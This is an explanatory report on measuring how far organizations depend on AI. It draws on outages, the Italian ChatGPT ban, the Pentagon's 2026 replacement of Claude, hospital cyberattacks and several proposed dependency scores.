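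The classes leave a lot to judgment, as Shelby concedes. A numerical score would be an obvious next step, and the fallback ratio could be part of it. With 40% capacity and a tolerance of 1,500 claims, the insurer's AI is degradable in a two-day outage but irreducible in a three-day one, unless another model can replace it in time. The class therefore also has to specify the length of the outage. No one has shown that firms with more Tier 1 components suffer more harm. Shelby gives three illustrative examples but no data on outcomes.

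### Systems that fail while running

Staff notice an outage within minutes, but silent degradation can go unnoticed for months. In silent degradation, a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. This can begin when a provider changes the model behind a service, or when the people using the service change. Shelby describes a lender that moves into a new group of borrowers. The credit model scores every application promptly and the availability monitors show no fault, but the scores fit the new borrowers less and less well. Because the lender set its tolerance in hours of downtime, this decline never breaches it.

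Suppose an update raises the error rate of the insurer's AI from 2% to 6%. On 1,000 claims a day, this adds 40 wrong decisions daily, or 1,800 after 45 days, which is as many claims as the three-day outage left unsettled. By then the AI has settled 45,000 claims, about 2,700 of them wrongly. The insurer has a list of the claims that the outage left unsettled, but no list of the claims that the AI settled wrongly.

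Shelby recommends monitoring the input data for changes, checking outputs against cases with known answers, and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure. If the insurer adds 50 old claims with known answers to each day's batch, it checks 350 a week. It should find about 7 errors if nothing has changed and about 21 after the update, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

But this wouldn't help the lender, because its model hasn't changed and would do as well as ever on old applications. The lender would have to notice that its applicants no longer resemble the people in its old records, and then find out how accurate the scores are for the new applicants. That could take years, because borrowers need time to repay or default.

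Shelby accepts that firms can monitor a model they host much more easily than one they reach through an outside provider's interface, where the provider may change the version without notice. Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so investigators may not be able to reproduce a bad decision.

Low fallback capacity makes a silent failure worse even after somebody spots it. The insurer can leave the faulty system on and get 60 claims a day wrong, or turn it off and leave 600 a day unsettled. A manager might well keep it running until the provider has a fix. With enough assessors, the manager could turn it off at once.

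### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals have a lot of experience working without their usual systems because criminals often disable those systems in cyberattacks. Most of the systems lost are ordinary software rather than AI, but losing either leaves staff to do by hand, at short notice, what machines have done for years.

Many hospitals cope well without their computer systems, judging by admissions. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, studied a 2017 ransomware attack on England's National Health Service. Ransomware locks an organization's files so that the attackers can demand payment. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than usual, and 4% fewer emergency patients.

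*When all computers shut down*, a study of a general hospital after a 2021 cyberattack, found a bigger drop. Weekly emergency room admissions averaged 2,084, down from 2,480 in 2019, and the share of beds in use fell from 83% to 64%. Births, outpatient visits and heart catheterizations did not change significantly. The pandemic began between the two periods, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

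The 94% and 84% figures measure admissions, not fallback capacity. They don't show whether staff treated the patients to standard and on time. A hospital may also admit fewer patients than it could treat, for instance because ambulances go elsewhere.

Neighbouring hospitals take on some of the work that an attacked hospital can't do. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a healthcare organization that spent a month under attack. The two departments' own computers worked, but their visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More patients arrived by ambulance, people waited longer, and more of them left before anyone had seen them.

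Delays like these can be fatal. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries. In one finding it includes, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals next to one under attack. The number of patients was probably small, since one such survivor among 22 would be 4.5%, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss.

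Weaker evidence comes from *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals that covered WannaCry only as a side issue. Hospitals affected by the attack had higher standardized mortality in 2017. But the attack disrupted them for only about a week, which is very little time to change a whole year's death rate, and hospitals with neglected computers may well have had other problems that raised mortality.

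Most hospitals have written procedures for working on paper, but these disruptions suggest that staff cannot do everything the procedures require. Straw and colleagues note that practitioners attribute the harm largely to insufficient clinical preparedness and a poor understanding of how IT failures affect patient care. According to the review, attacks have disabled telephones, pagers, laboratory systems and electronic records. A ward that plans to write its notes on paper and phone the laboratory for results will therefore struggle if its phones use the network that was attacked. Some patients and staff wrote on Reddit that electronic door systems had kept people from giving life-saving treatment.

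This evidence is indirect, because Straw and colleagues did not set out to compare each hospital's plan with what its staff then managed to do. The review was also less likely to include hospitals that coped well, because a study qualified only if it reported effects on care. On the other hand, some harm goes unrecorded because an attack can disable the system staff use to report it.

The review identifies two groups of patients at particular risk. Some, such as people with strokes or major injuries, cannot wait. Others, such as people with cancer or diabetes, depend on digital systems for their treatment and can get worse quickly. A ratio that counts every task equally does not reflect these risks. A hospital that keeps 94% of its work going gets the same score whether the missing 6% is routine check-ups or stroke care, although losing stroke care is far worse for patients.

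### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Shelby's Tier 2 includes both firms that could switch to another model and firms that could return to manual work. Both would survive losing their current supplier, but only firms with a manual process could carry on if AI as a whole became unavailable. The US Defense Department's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2026 was a large test of switching.

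Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks until early that year, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*.

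The government argued that the military must be able to use software for all lawful purposes, and that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise operations. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government was retaliating against it for its views. A judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another 2–1 in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

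Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, largely because they covered different tasks. A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosts Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that installing another model is simple. But in March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, the head of a security contractor, estimated in a Reuters report carried in Air Force Times that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

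Much of the work involved what people had built around the model. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool.

Many users resisted replacing Claude. Some delayed because they were still creating workflows with it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. One IT contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. This resistance shows that people preferred Claude and stood to lose work by switching, but not that they couldn't manage without it.

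*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% had moved. He said Maven had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. This was a spoken estimate from an official defending the policy, and he didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or the amount of work.

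In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But the BBC reported the same month that Claude was still in use. Both could be right if Sankar was thinking mainly of Palantir's own platform.

Although some use remains, the department seems to have replaced most of its use of its only classified language model in little more than six months, which is strong evidence of substitutability. The conditions were favourable. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks. The department also had months of notice, unlike users caught by a short unplanned chatbot outage.

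The switch may still have caused problems that a percentage doesn't measure. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that operators learn a model's typical mistakes by using it. For a while after a switch, they may look for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Michael, by contrast, said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude.

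The episode shows almost nothing about how the department would manage with no AI at all. The closest evidence is an official's remark to Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in tools like Excel, but nobody reported how much slower that was.

Sankar's own figures suggest that some work could be much slower without AI. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to 4. Sankar's company sells the system, so the figures need independent support. But if they are right, and commanders come to expect a plan like this every working day, the fallback capacity would be only 10%, because even if all 50 planners were still there and in practice, they would need ten working days to produce one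 plan. So even if replacing Claude had no operational impact, as claimed, the work could still depend very heavily on AI.

### Counting suppliers

Michael told reporters that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model". His remedy was to use several models. Using several protects an organization only if the suppliers don't fail at the same time, which depends on what they share.

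Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If three AI suppliers handle 60%, 30% and 10% of an industry's claims, the index is:

60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600

A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. But if three of those four suppliers run their models on one cloud company's servers and the fourth uses another's, the index for cloud services is 75² + 25² = 6,250. Someone who measured only the market for models would think the industry much safer than it is.

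The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a case study of this layered supply chain. The board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, notes that some technology companies now offer both the models and the infrastructure they run on. It suggests indicators of suppliers' criticality, concentration, substitutability and importance to the financial system. Market share measures only concentration. A supplier that writes 60% of insurers' letters may matter less than one that handles 20% of their payments, and firms can tolerate a dominant supplier more easily if they can replace it quickly.

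Few authorities collect enough data to calculate all this. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Many respondents asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical it was. They also defined AI differently, and most of their data collections were voluntary for firms. The board suggests proxies where direct data are missing, though it finds it difficult to match indicators to particular vulnerabilities. It found that use of generative AI for critical functions appeared limited at the time, but this may no longer be true a year later.

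Firms can also reduce their own concentration while increasing the industry's. If ten insurers of equal size each use a different AI supplier, one supplier's failure takes out one insurer's whole system and stops a tenth of the industry's claims. If all ten instead divide their work equally between the same two suppliers, no insurer depends entirely on one supplier, but a single supplier's failure stops half of the industry's claims.

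If every supplier is equally likely to fail, the average loss over many years is the same with two suppliers as with ten, because two suppliers fail less often. But with two, the worst days are worse and less help is available. When one of ten suppliers fails, nine insurers are still working normally and could lend staff to the tenth, much as the neighbouring emergency departments took in extra patients. With only two suppliers, every insurer is short of assessors at the same time.

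Fallback plans can overlap in the same way. Suppose each of the ten insurers has a fallback capacity of 40% and plans to cover the missing 600 claims a day by hiring 60 contract assessors from an agency. If they all name the same agency and it has only 60 assessors, each plan would work if one insurer's system failed, but in a shared outage the agency could cover only one insurer's shortfall. Shelby notes that no single firm can fully observe how far others depend on the same AI providers, and insurers have the same difficulty seeing how far others depend on the agency. A regulator could detect the overlap by collecting all ten plans and asking where the extra assessors would come from.

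## What outages and bans reveal

When an AI service goes down, its users have to work without it. If the cause is unrelated to them, the fall in their output shows how much of that output depended on the service. Outage sensitivity is the proportional fall in output while the service is unavailable. An insurer that settles 1,000 claims a day with AI and 400 without it has an outage sensitivity of 60%.

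Outage sensitivity measures what an organization actually did without the system, which can differ from its fallback capacity, or what it could have done. For example, assessors who can settle claims by hand may just wait for the system to come back. Outage sensitivity also reflects dependence more than reliance. An insurer whose AI settles most claims relies on it heavily, but loses little in an outage if the assessors can easily take over.

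The raw fall in output can mislead, because output varies for other reasons. Suppose a claims system fails from ten until noon on a Tuesday just before a holiday. Some of the insurer's offices use that system, and others use one from a different supplier:

| Offices | Claims settled, usual Tuesday | Claims settled, this Tuesday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the failed system | 100 | 63 | −37 |
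| On the other system | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The offices whose system kept working settled 10 fewer claims than usual, presumably because of the holiday. Without the outage, the affected offices would probably have settled 90, also 10 fewer than usual. They settled 63, so the outage reduced their settlements by 27, and their outage sensitivity is 27 ÷ 90, or 30%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it is also used to separate skill loss from harder claims.

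A researcher can check that the two groups of offices are comparable by running a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a Tuesday when nothing failed. The result should be close to zero. If the service failed because too many people were using it at once, the day was unusually busy, and a comparison with ordinary days would understate the loss.

### ChatGPT outages and share trading

Stock markets suit this method because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and searched the news to check that no other service had failed at the same time.

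Their university, Singapore Management University, has published two different figures for the size of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives roughly 6%. Neither article explains the difference, so the safest estimate is a fall of between 6% and 10%.

Investors probably used ChatGPT to digest information before trading, not to place the trades themselves. According to Chong, volume did not drop until about 30 minutes into an outage, but it would have dropped at once if ChatGPT had been placing trades. The fall was also larger for companies with fresh news and those whose owners included more institutions that trade in and out quickly.

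An earlier version of the paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024), used the change in trading volume during outages to estimate, for each company, how much of the trading in its shares was assisted by AI. This measures AI use by the people who trade the shares, not by the company itself. The estimates are probably noisy, because eight outages averaging two hours provide only about 16 hours of trading per company.

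The idea could be useful outside finance. A supplier's outage affects all its customers at once, so a regulator with hourly output figures could rank a hundred insurers by outage sensitivity without sending out a questionnaire.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studied small investors over a longer period, using 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. The study compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes, for the same share, on the previous five trading days, because every US share was exposed to the outages and there was no unaffected group to compare with. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

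A placebo test found no significant effect. The result also held after the study left out days with company news, days with inflation or interest-rate announcements, and outages shorter than half an hour. However, the 1.56 million observations of 2,340 shares all come from the same 21 outages and the days around them, so anything else that moved the market during an outage would affect thousands of observations at once. Even by the study's own estimate of the uncertainty, the true fall in volume could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

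These percentages average over users and non-users of ChatGPT. Xiaoxue He cites surveys in which more than 40% of small investors said they used generative AI for investment decisions. If those users do 40% of the trading, and everyone else traded as much as before, a 5.6% overall fall means a 14% fall among users. An industry can therefore show a low outage sensitivity while some of its firms are in serious trouble.

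The two studies disagree about whether the lost trades were good for the market. Both found that share prices were less volatile during outages. Cheng and colleagues read this as a sign that fewer informed investors were trading, and they find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT gives many small investors similar ideas at the same time, which makes them overreact together, and that outages interrupt this. Volatility fell by 9% during outages, and trading costs also fell.

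Both results could be right, since one comes mainly from professionals and the other from amateurs. But a drop in output isn't the same as harm. If ChatGPT was leading small investors into bad trades, for example, the outage helped those who relied on it most.

### Reliance inferred from trades

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, estimated investment firms' reliance on AI without waiting for an outage. Large US investment firms disclose their shareholdings every quarter, which shows roughly what they bought and sold. The researchers had ChatGPT assess transcripts of the calls in which companies discuss their results with investors, then checked how well its assessments explained each investment firm's trades.

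GenAI Reliance measures how much more of the variation in a firm's trades can be explained by adding ChatGPT's assessments to ordinary financial data. If financial data explain 20% of the variation, and financial data plus ChatGPT's assessments explain 25%, the firm's score is 5 percentage points.

A hedge fund could get a high score without using AI at all, if its analysts listened to the same calls and drew the same conclusions as ChatGPT. But Sheng and colleagues found that the share of hedge funds whose trades showed a statistically clear link to ChatGPT's assessments rose from 21% in 2022 to over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024, after allowing for false positives of about 2%. Human analysts had been listening to these calls for years, so their conclusions can't easily explain a sudden rise. In the researchers' survey, fund managers who said they used generative AI also tended to have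 higher scores.

The 21% figure for 2022 looks high, given that ChatGPT came out at the end of November. The researchers point out that programmers could use its underlying model from March of that year.

The score measures reliance, not dependence, because it can't show what a fund would do if ChatGPT disappeared. Among hedge funds, moving from the lower quarter of scores to the upper quarter was associated with annual returns 2 to 4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for risk, so a high score isn't a bad sign. Other investment firms saw no significant benefit.

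The method could also work in other industries where an outsider can see both the decisions and the information behind them. A regulator could run an insurer's claim files through a common model and test how much the model's answers add to an explanation of the insurer's payments. The test would miss an insurer's reliance on AI if that AI's answers differed from those of the regulator's model.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

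Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, far longer than an outage, which lasts hours. On 31 March the country's data protection authority ordered a halt over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. The ban was unexpected and unrelated to ChatGPT's effect on productivity, so researchers could treat it much like an outage.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. They used public records for more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The comparison covered four working days before the ban and four after, ending before the Easter holiday.

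On a typical day, about 23% of users did some productive work on the site. The ban did not significantly change this overall. The estimate is a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 4% fall in activity to a 9% rise. But Italian users' chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by almost a third.

Without ChatGPT, the share of less experienced programmers doing productive work rose by about 8%, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. Placebo tests on the previous week and the week before Easter 2022 found nothing similar. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers. They cite a study in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and readers overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. They accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

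An outage sensitivity below zero would be evidence of over-reliance in the comparative sense, because the less experienced programmers did better using another method. But "less experienced" here means only that someone opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, which could include people with six years on the site and many more as programmers. The gain also shrank after the first two days.

A longer study of the same ban reached a different result. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and that beginners benefited most from having it. They argue that four days is too short to see the effect, because software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing.

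The difference in window length could explain why only one study found an overall fall, since a programmer who has already planned the week's work can keep writing the code. It explains less well why beginners gained in one study and lost in the other. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, which may account for some of the disagreement. Running the longer study's method on only the first four days would help show how much the window length matters.

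Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up fewer new programming languages during the ban, which they call an 8.4% fall in skill acquisition. This may be closer to a measure of dependence, because someone who writes in a new language only while ChatGPT is available has not necessarily learned it.

The largest estimated effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban was on share prices. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted Italian companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or help with, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares of the more exposed Italian companies lagged those of the less exposed by about 9%. To check whether the more exposed companies were simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy, the researchers repeated the analysis for August 2022, when the rating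 agency Moody's issued a negative outlook for the country, and found no similar effect.

Companies could lose 9% of their value when programmers lost so little output mainly because a share price reflects many years of expected profits. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for a month would lower its value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have been worried about more than April's work. They may have feared that Italy or the EU would restrict AI again, and Bertomeu and colleagues offer this kind of uncertainty as a reason the shares had not recovered two months after the ban ended.

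The 9% is also a gap between companies, and the Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. Exposure means that ChatGPT could have done the work, whether or not the company had ever used it.

The two groups also differed in how easily they could get around the ban. Searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped in the days after the ban began. Bertomeu and colleagues note that many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms and can install what they like, while a listed company may forbid such tools on its network. GitHub Copilot also kept working in Italy throughout the ban.

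Their evidence on financial analysts is closer to a measure of outage sensitivity, because it counts the work analysts produced. During the ban, analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than analysts abroad who covered the same company, so news about the company can't explain the gap. In a later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues tested for AI-generated text and found that the Italian analysts' use of AI had fallen. This check matters because the ban couldn't show how much analysts depended on AI if they had all evaded it.

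### People who go without

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what people do all day when the tool is gone, which output figures don't show. The researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, 200 in all, and gave interviews afterwards.

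Many participants put work off. One graduate student admitted postponing tasks and said it was time to start on them now that the study was over. Some lowered their standards. The same student normally had ChatGPT correct emails to a professor and decided that they "didn't have to write perfect English" that week. An English teacher was surprised by how long it took to find materials, and rearranged the schedule or worked overtime.

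A count of finished work would not reliably show any of this, because people can keep the count up by working overtime or doing the work badly. A manager who looked only at output might conclude that they hardly needed AI.

Participants also reported benefits, saying they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Some who turned to colleagues found them more helpful than a chatbot. Oh et al. interpret the disruption as a sign that people had reorganized their work around instant help, not as proof of lost skill. The study had ten participants, most of them students, and no comparison group, so it can show what kinds of things happen but not how often.

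One student said they would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported a similar difficulty in 2026 in its research on software developers, some of whom were unwilling to do tasks without AI. Such reluctance is a serious problem for experiments on AI's effect, which need people willing to work without AI to provide a comparison.

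An experiment can understate AI's benefit even if only some tasks are missing from it. Suppose ten programming tasks each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour and the other five to three hours. AI then saves 20 hours out of 40, or 50%. If programmers refuse to do the first five by hand and enter only the others, the measured saving will be 25%. The tasks on which people depend most heavily drop out first, so growing dependence can look like a shrinking benefit. Researchers could report the share of tasks that people refuse to do unaided as a simple proxy for dependence.

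Outages avoid the problem because they don't ask for volunteers.

### What an outage can miss

Delayed work is probably the most common problem with using outages and bans to measure reliance. In the example of the two-hour failure, the offices settled 27 fewer claims. If they make up those 27 claims by Friday, their sensitivity is 30% measured over the outage and zero measured over the week. Both figures are correct, but the first matters more to someone waiting for an urgent payment, and the second matters more for the insurer's annual results. The trading studies cover only the hours of the outage, so they count a purchase as lost even if the investor made it later that afternoon.

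Short outages may also end before anyone runs out of work to do. Investors seem to have had about half an hour's worth of information in hand when ChatGPT failed. An assessor with a morning's files already summarized could work until lunch without noticing an outage. Low sensitivity to a two-hour outage is therefore very weak evidence about a two-week one, and an insurer with an impact tolerance of two and a half days needs to know what happens on the third day.

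Users can switch to another model too. Xiaoxue He accepts that investors may have done so during the outages, which would mean the estimates understate the effect of AI in general. For example, if losing all AI would have a 10% effect, but 30% of the affected work moves to a rival without loss, the measured effect will be 7%. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several tools, so he considers the fear of a market shutdown from a single outage "unwarranted". Cheng also pointed out that the competing tools are all language models and can be wrong in the same way.

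LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that examines how shares react to news with and without outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. What an organization should measure depends on what it fears. If it fears a dispute with its supplier, like the Pentagon's, its measure of reliance should account for switching to another supplier, which is a real defence. If it fears a failure that takes down every supplier, it should block the alternatives during the test.

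Such failures do happen. Oh and colleagues mention a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, which took down ChatGPT along with other services. But a fall in output that day could have come from losing any of those services.

Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, report productivity gains from AI of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments. They take this as a sign that AI is hard to integrate into real work. Natural experiments probably also find smaller gains because they include people who don't use AI. Everyone in the AI group of a trial has the tool, whereas many programmers in Italy may never have opened ChatGPT.

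The age of the data is harder to fix. The Italian ban and almost all of these outages date from 2023 and 2024, when a person typically asked a chatbot a question and then used the answer. If the chatbot failed, that person was still there to do the work. When an AI agent takes in a claim, checks the policy and sends the payment, an outage stops the whole process, and there may be nobody there to take over. An insurer that lets agents settle 800 of its 1,000 daily claims could lose 80% of its output within seconds. But software can also switch to a second provider within seconds if someone has set that up. The figures of 5% to 10% are therefore poor guides to today's outages, and it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low.

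### Switching the system off on purpose

The simplest way for a firm to examine its own reliance on AI before an outage is to work through a hypothetical one on paper. *AI Resilient Future of Work* (2026), by Vedant Das Swain and Koustuv Saha, provides a framework for doing this, according to NYU Tandon's *Research News*. An organization imagines a workplace that uses AI, picks an event that removes it, such as a budget cut or a vendor dispute, and works through the aftermath. In one example, a care home can no longer afford its scheduling system and finds that what staff once kept in spreadsheets and handwritten logs is hard to recover. Because the workplaces are fictional and the framework produces no score, the exercise can suggest where to look for dependence but can't show that it exists.

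Actually switching AI off does provide evidence. An insurer with 20 claims teams could randomly select two each week to work without AI for three days, so that every team has one turn over ten weeks. The other 18 teams would serve as the comparison each week, and random selection would keep the switch-offs from systematically falling on the busiest days.

The insurer can also avoid the problems that make outages hard to interpret. It can block rival chatbots on its network, give the teams without AI the same mix of claims as everyone else, and not let them hand back the difficult ones. Besides counting claims, it can check a sample for errors, log overtime and measure how long each team takes to clear its backlog once the AI is back on. If it warns only half of the teams in advance, it will learn how much the warning helps.

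Including some teams that never had the AI would be better still. Suppose an insurer's teams settle 100 claims a day with AI and 60 when it is switched off, while teams that have always worked by hand settle 75. Outage sensitivity is 40%, but only 25 of the 40 lost claims reflect the help AI gives. The other 15 are lost because the switched-off teams now do worse than they would if the insurer had never bought the system.

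Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that second loss exists. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* includes a reading test in which about half of the 168 participants had AI at first. Everybody answered the last three questions unaided. The people who had lost the AI got 76% of those right and skipped more questions than the people who never had it, who got 89% right. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found no such harm.

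Those tasks are brief, and a drop right after the AI is withdrawn may again come from lower effort. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites a real workplace where customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains during system outages. In the example, a team that kept part of its gains in this way would settle more than 75 claims a day with the AI off. Many firms no longer have teams without AI to compare with, so they would have to use records from before they introduced it.

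A planned switch-off is still less disruptive than a real outage. Two teams without AI can ask the other 18 for help, and managers can end the test if the backlog grows too large, so the test likely understates what would happen if all 20 teams lost the system together. A three-day test also can't show what would happen in the third week, when people would be tired but might have found better ways to work.

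Switching a system off also doesn't show how staff cope when it stays on and gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes a stress test for this, in which researchers lower the quality of the AI's advice by a known amount and measure how much of their performance people keep. They also measure how well people do unaided, to avoid confusing resilience with ordinary competence. An insurer could run both this test and a shutdown on the same teams, because assessors who manage well without the system may still approve whatever it recommends when it is faulty.

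## Combining the measures into one score

A regulator who supervises 300 insurers would like a single number for each. Three of the measures so far fit on a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher is worse. They are decision share, skill loss (here, the fraction of their former unaided performance that staff have lost) and fallback shortfall, which is 1 minus fallback capacity. Suppose two insurers have these readings:

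| | Decision share | Skill loss | Fallback shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Firm B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At firm A the AI settles nearly every claim, but the firm has kept its assessors and they stay in practice. At firm B people still make most of the decisions, but they work from files that the AI prepares, and many of them can no longer prepare one themselves. Which firm looks riskier depends on how the regulator combines the readings:

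| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.57 | B |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Multiply the three | 0.02 | 0.17 | B, by far |

### What each rule assumes

An average lets a good reading make up for a bad one at a fixed rate. With equal weights, cutting decision share by 0.3 cancels out a rise of 0.3 in fallback shortfall, even if the firm could no longer get through an outage. The second set of weights makes decision share count three times as much as either of the other measures. If skill loss and fallback shortfall have equal weights, firm A scores higher than firm B once decision share has more than half the total weight.

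The effect of equal weights depends on how each measure is scaled. If the regulator counted losing half of one's unaided performance as 1, both firms' readings for skill loss would double (up to the maximum of 1). The gap between their averages would grow from 0.17 to 0.27 without any change at either firm.

Multiplying the measures means assuming that the three factors do harm only in combination, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. An insurer that lets AI settle every claim and has dismissed all but two assessors would score zero if those two were as skilled as ever. Multiplying also widens the gap between firms. Taking the cube root of each product makes the scores easier to compare with the original readings, and gives 0.26 for firm A and 0.55 for firm B.

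All three rules treat the readings as parts of one quantity, which is doubtful because decision share and skill loss need not rise and fall together. Skill loss and fallback shortfall also overlap. Work that assessors can no longer do to standard doesn't count towards fallback capacity, so adding the two measures counts some of the same weakness twice. Firm A may also be at an earlier stage than firm B. If its assessors get less practice from now on, its skill loss could be much higher in five years.

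Estimating harm directly would avoid subjective weights. Suppose each firm has 1,000 claims a day, the AI gets 2% of the claims it settles wrong, and fully skilled staff would catch half of those errors. Firm A's staff have lost 10% of their skill and catch 45%, while firm B's have lost 60% and catch 20%. Firm A's AI then makes 18 errors a day, and 9.9 of them reach customers. Firm B's AI makes 8, and 6.4 reach customers. Over a year, firm A sends out about 1,280 more wrong settlements than firm B, but firm B leaves 500 more claims unsettled on each day of an outage.

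If a late settlement is as bad as a wrong one, firm A does more harm as long as outages total less than about two and a half days a year. If a wrong settlement is five times as bad as a late one, that limit rises to nearly 13 days. So no fixed set of weights can suit every deployment, because the right weights depend on how often the AI errs, how often it goes down and how much each kind of failure matters.

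### Scores on offer

Consultants and vendors already promote dependency indices. *The AI Criticality Index*, from Corinium, which runs conferences for data executives, promotes an interview about an index of how critical AI is to a business. The index is supposed to improve on adoption rates and token counts, and to show what would happen if a major AI provider suddenly became unavailable. VKTR's *Is AI Making Your Organization More Productive or More Dependent?* offers a download called the SOVEREIGN AI Dependency Risk Assessment, which covers reliance on AI output, hidden costs, vendor lock-in and gaps in workforce readiness.

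Those topics are sensible, but neither promotional page gives a scoring rule. Neither reports whether a repeat assessment gives the same result, whether two assessors agree, or whether organizations with high scores later suffer more harm. Until the sellers publish such tests, a buyer should treat the scores as a consultant's judgment from a structured conversation.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) publishes its scoring rule. It scores a company from 0 to 10 on each of six dimensions, with written descriptions of what earns a 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and takes the unweighted average. However, it measures how far a company has adopted AI, not how much the company depends on it. A company that earns more than 40% of its revenue from products built around AI gets a 9 on the relevant dimension, though someone worried about dependence might see that as a warning.

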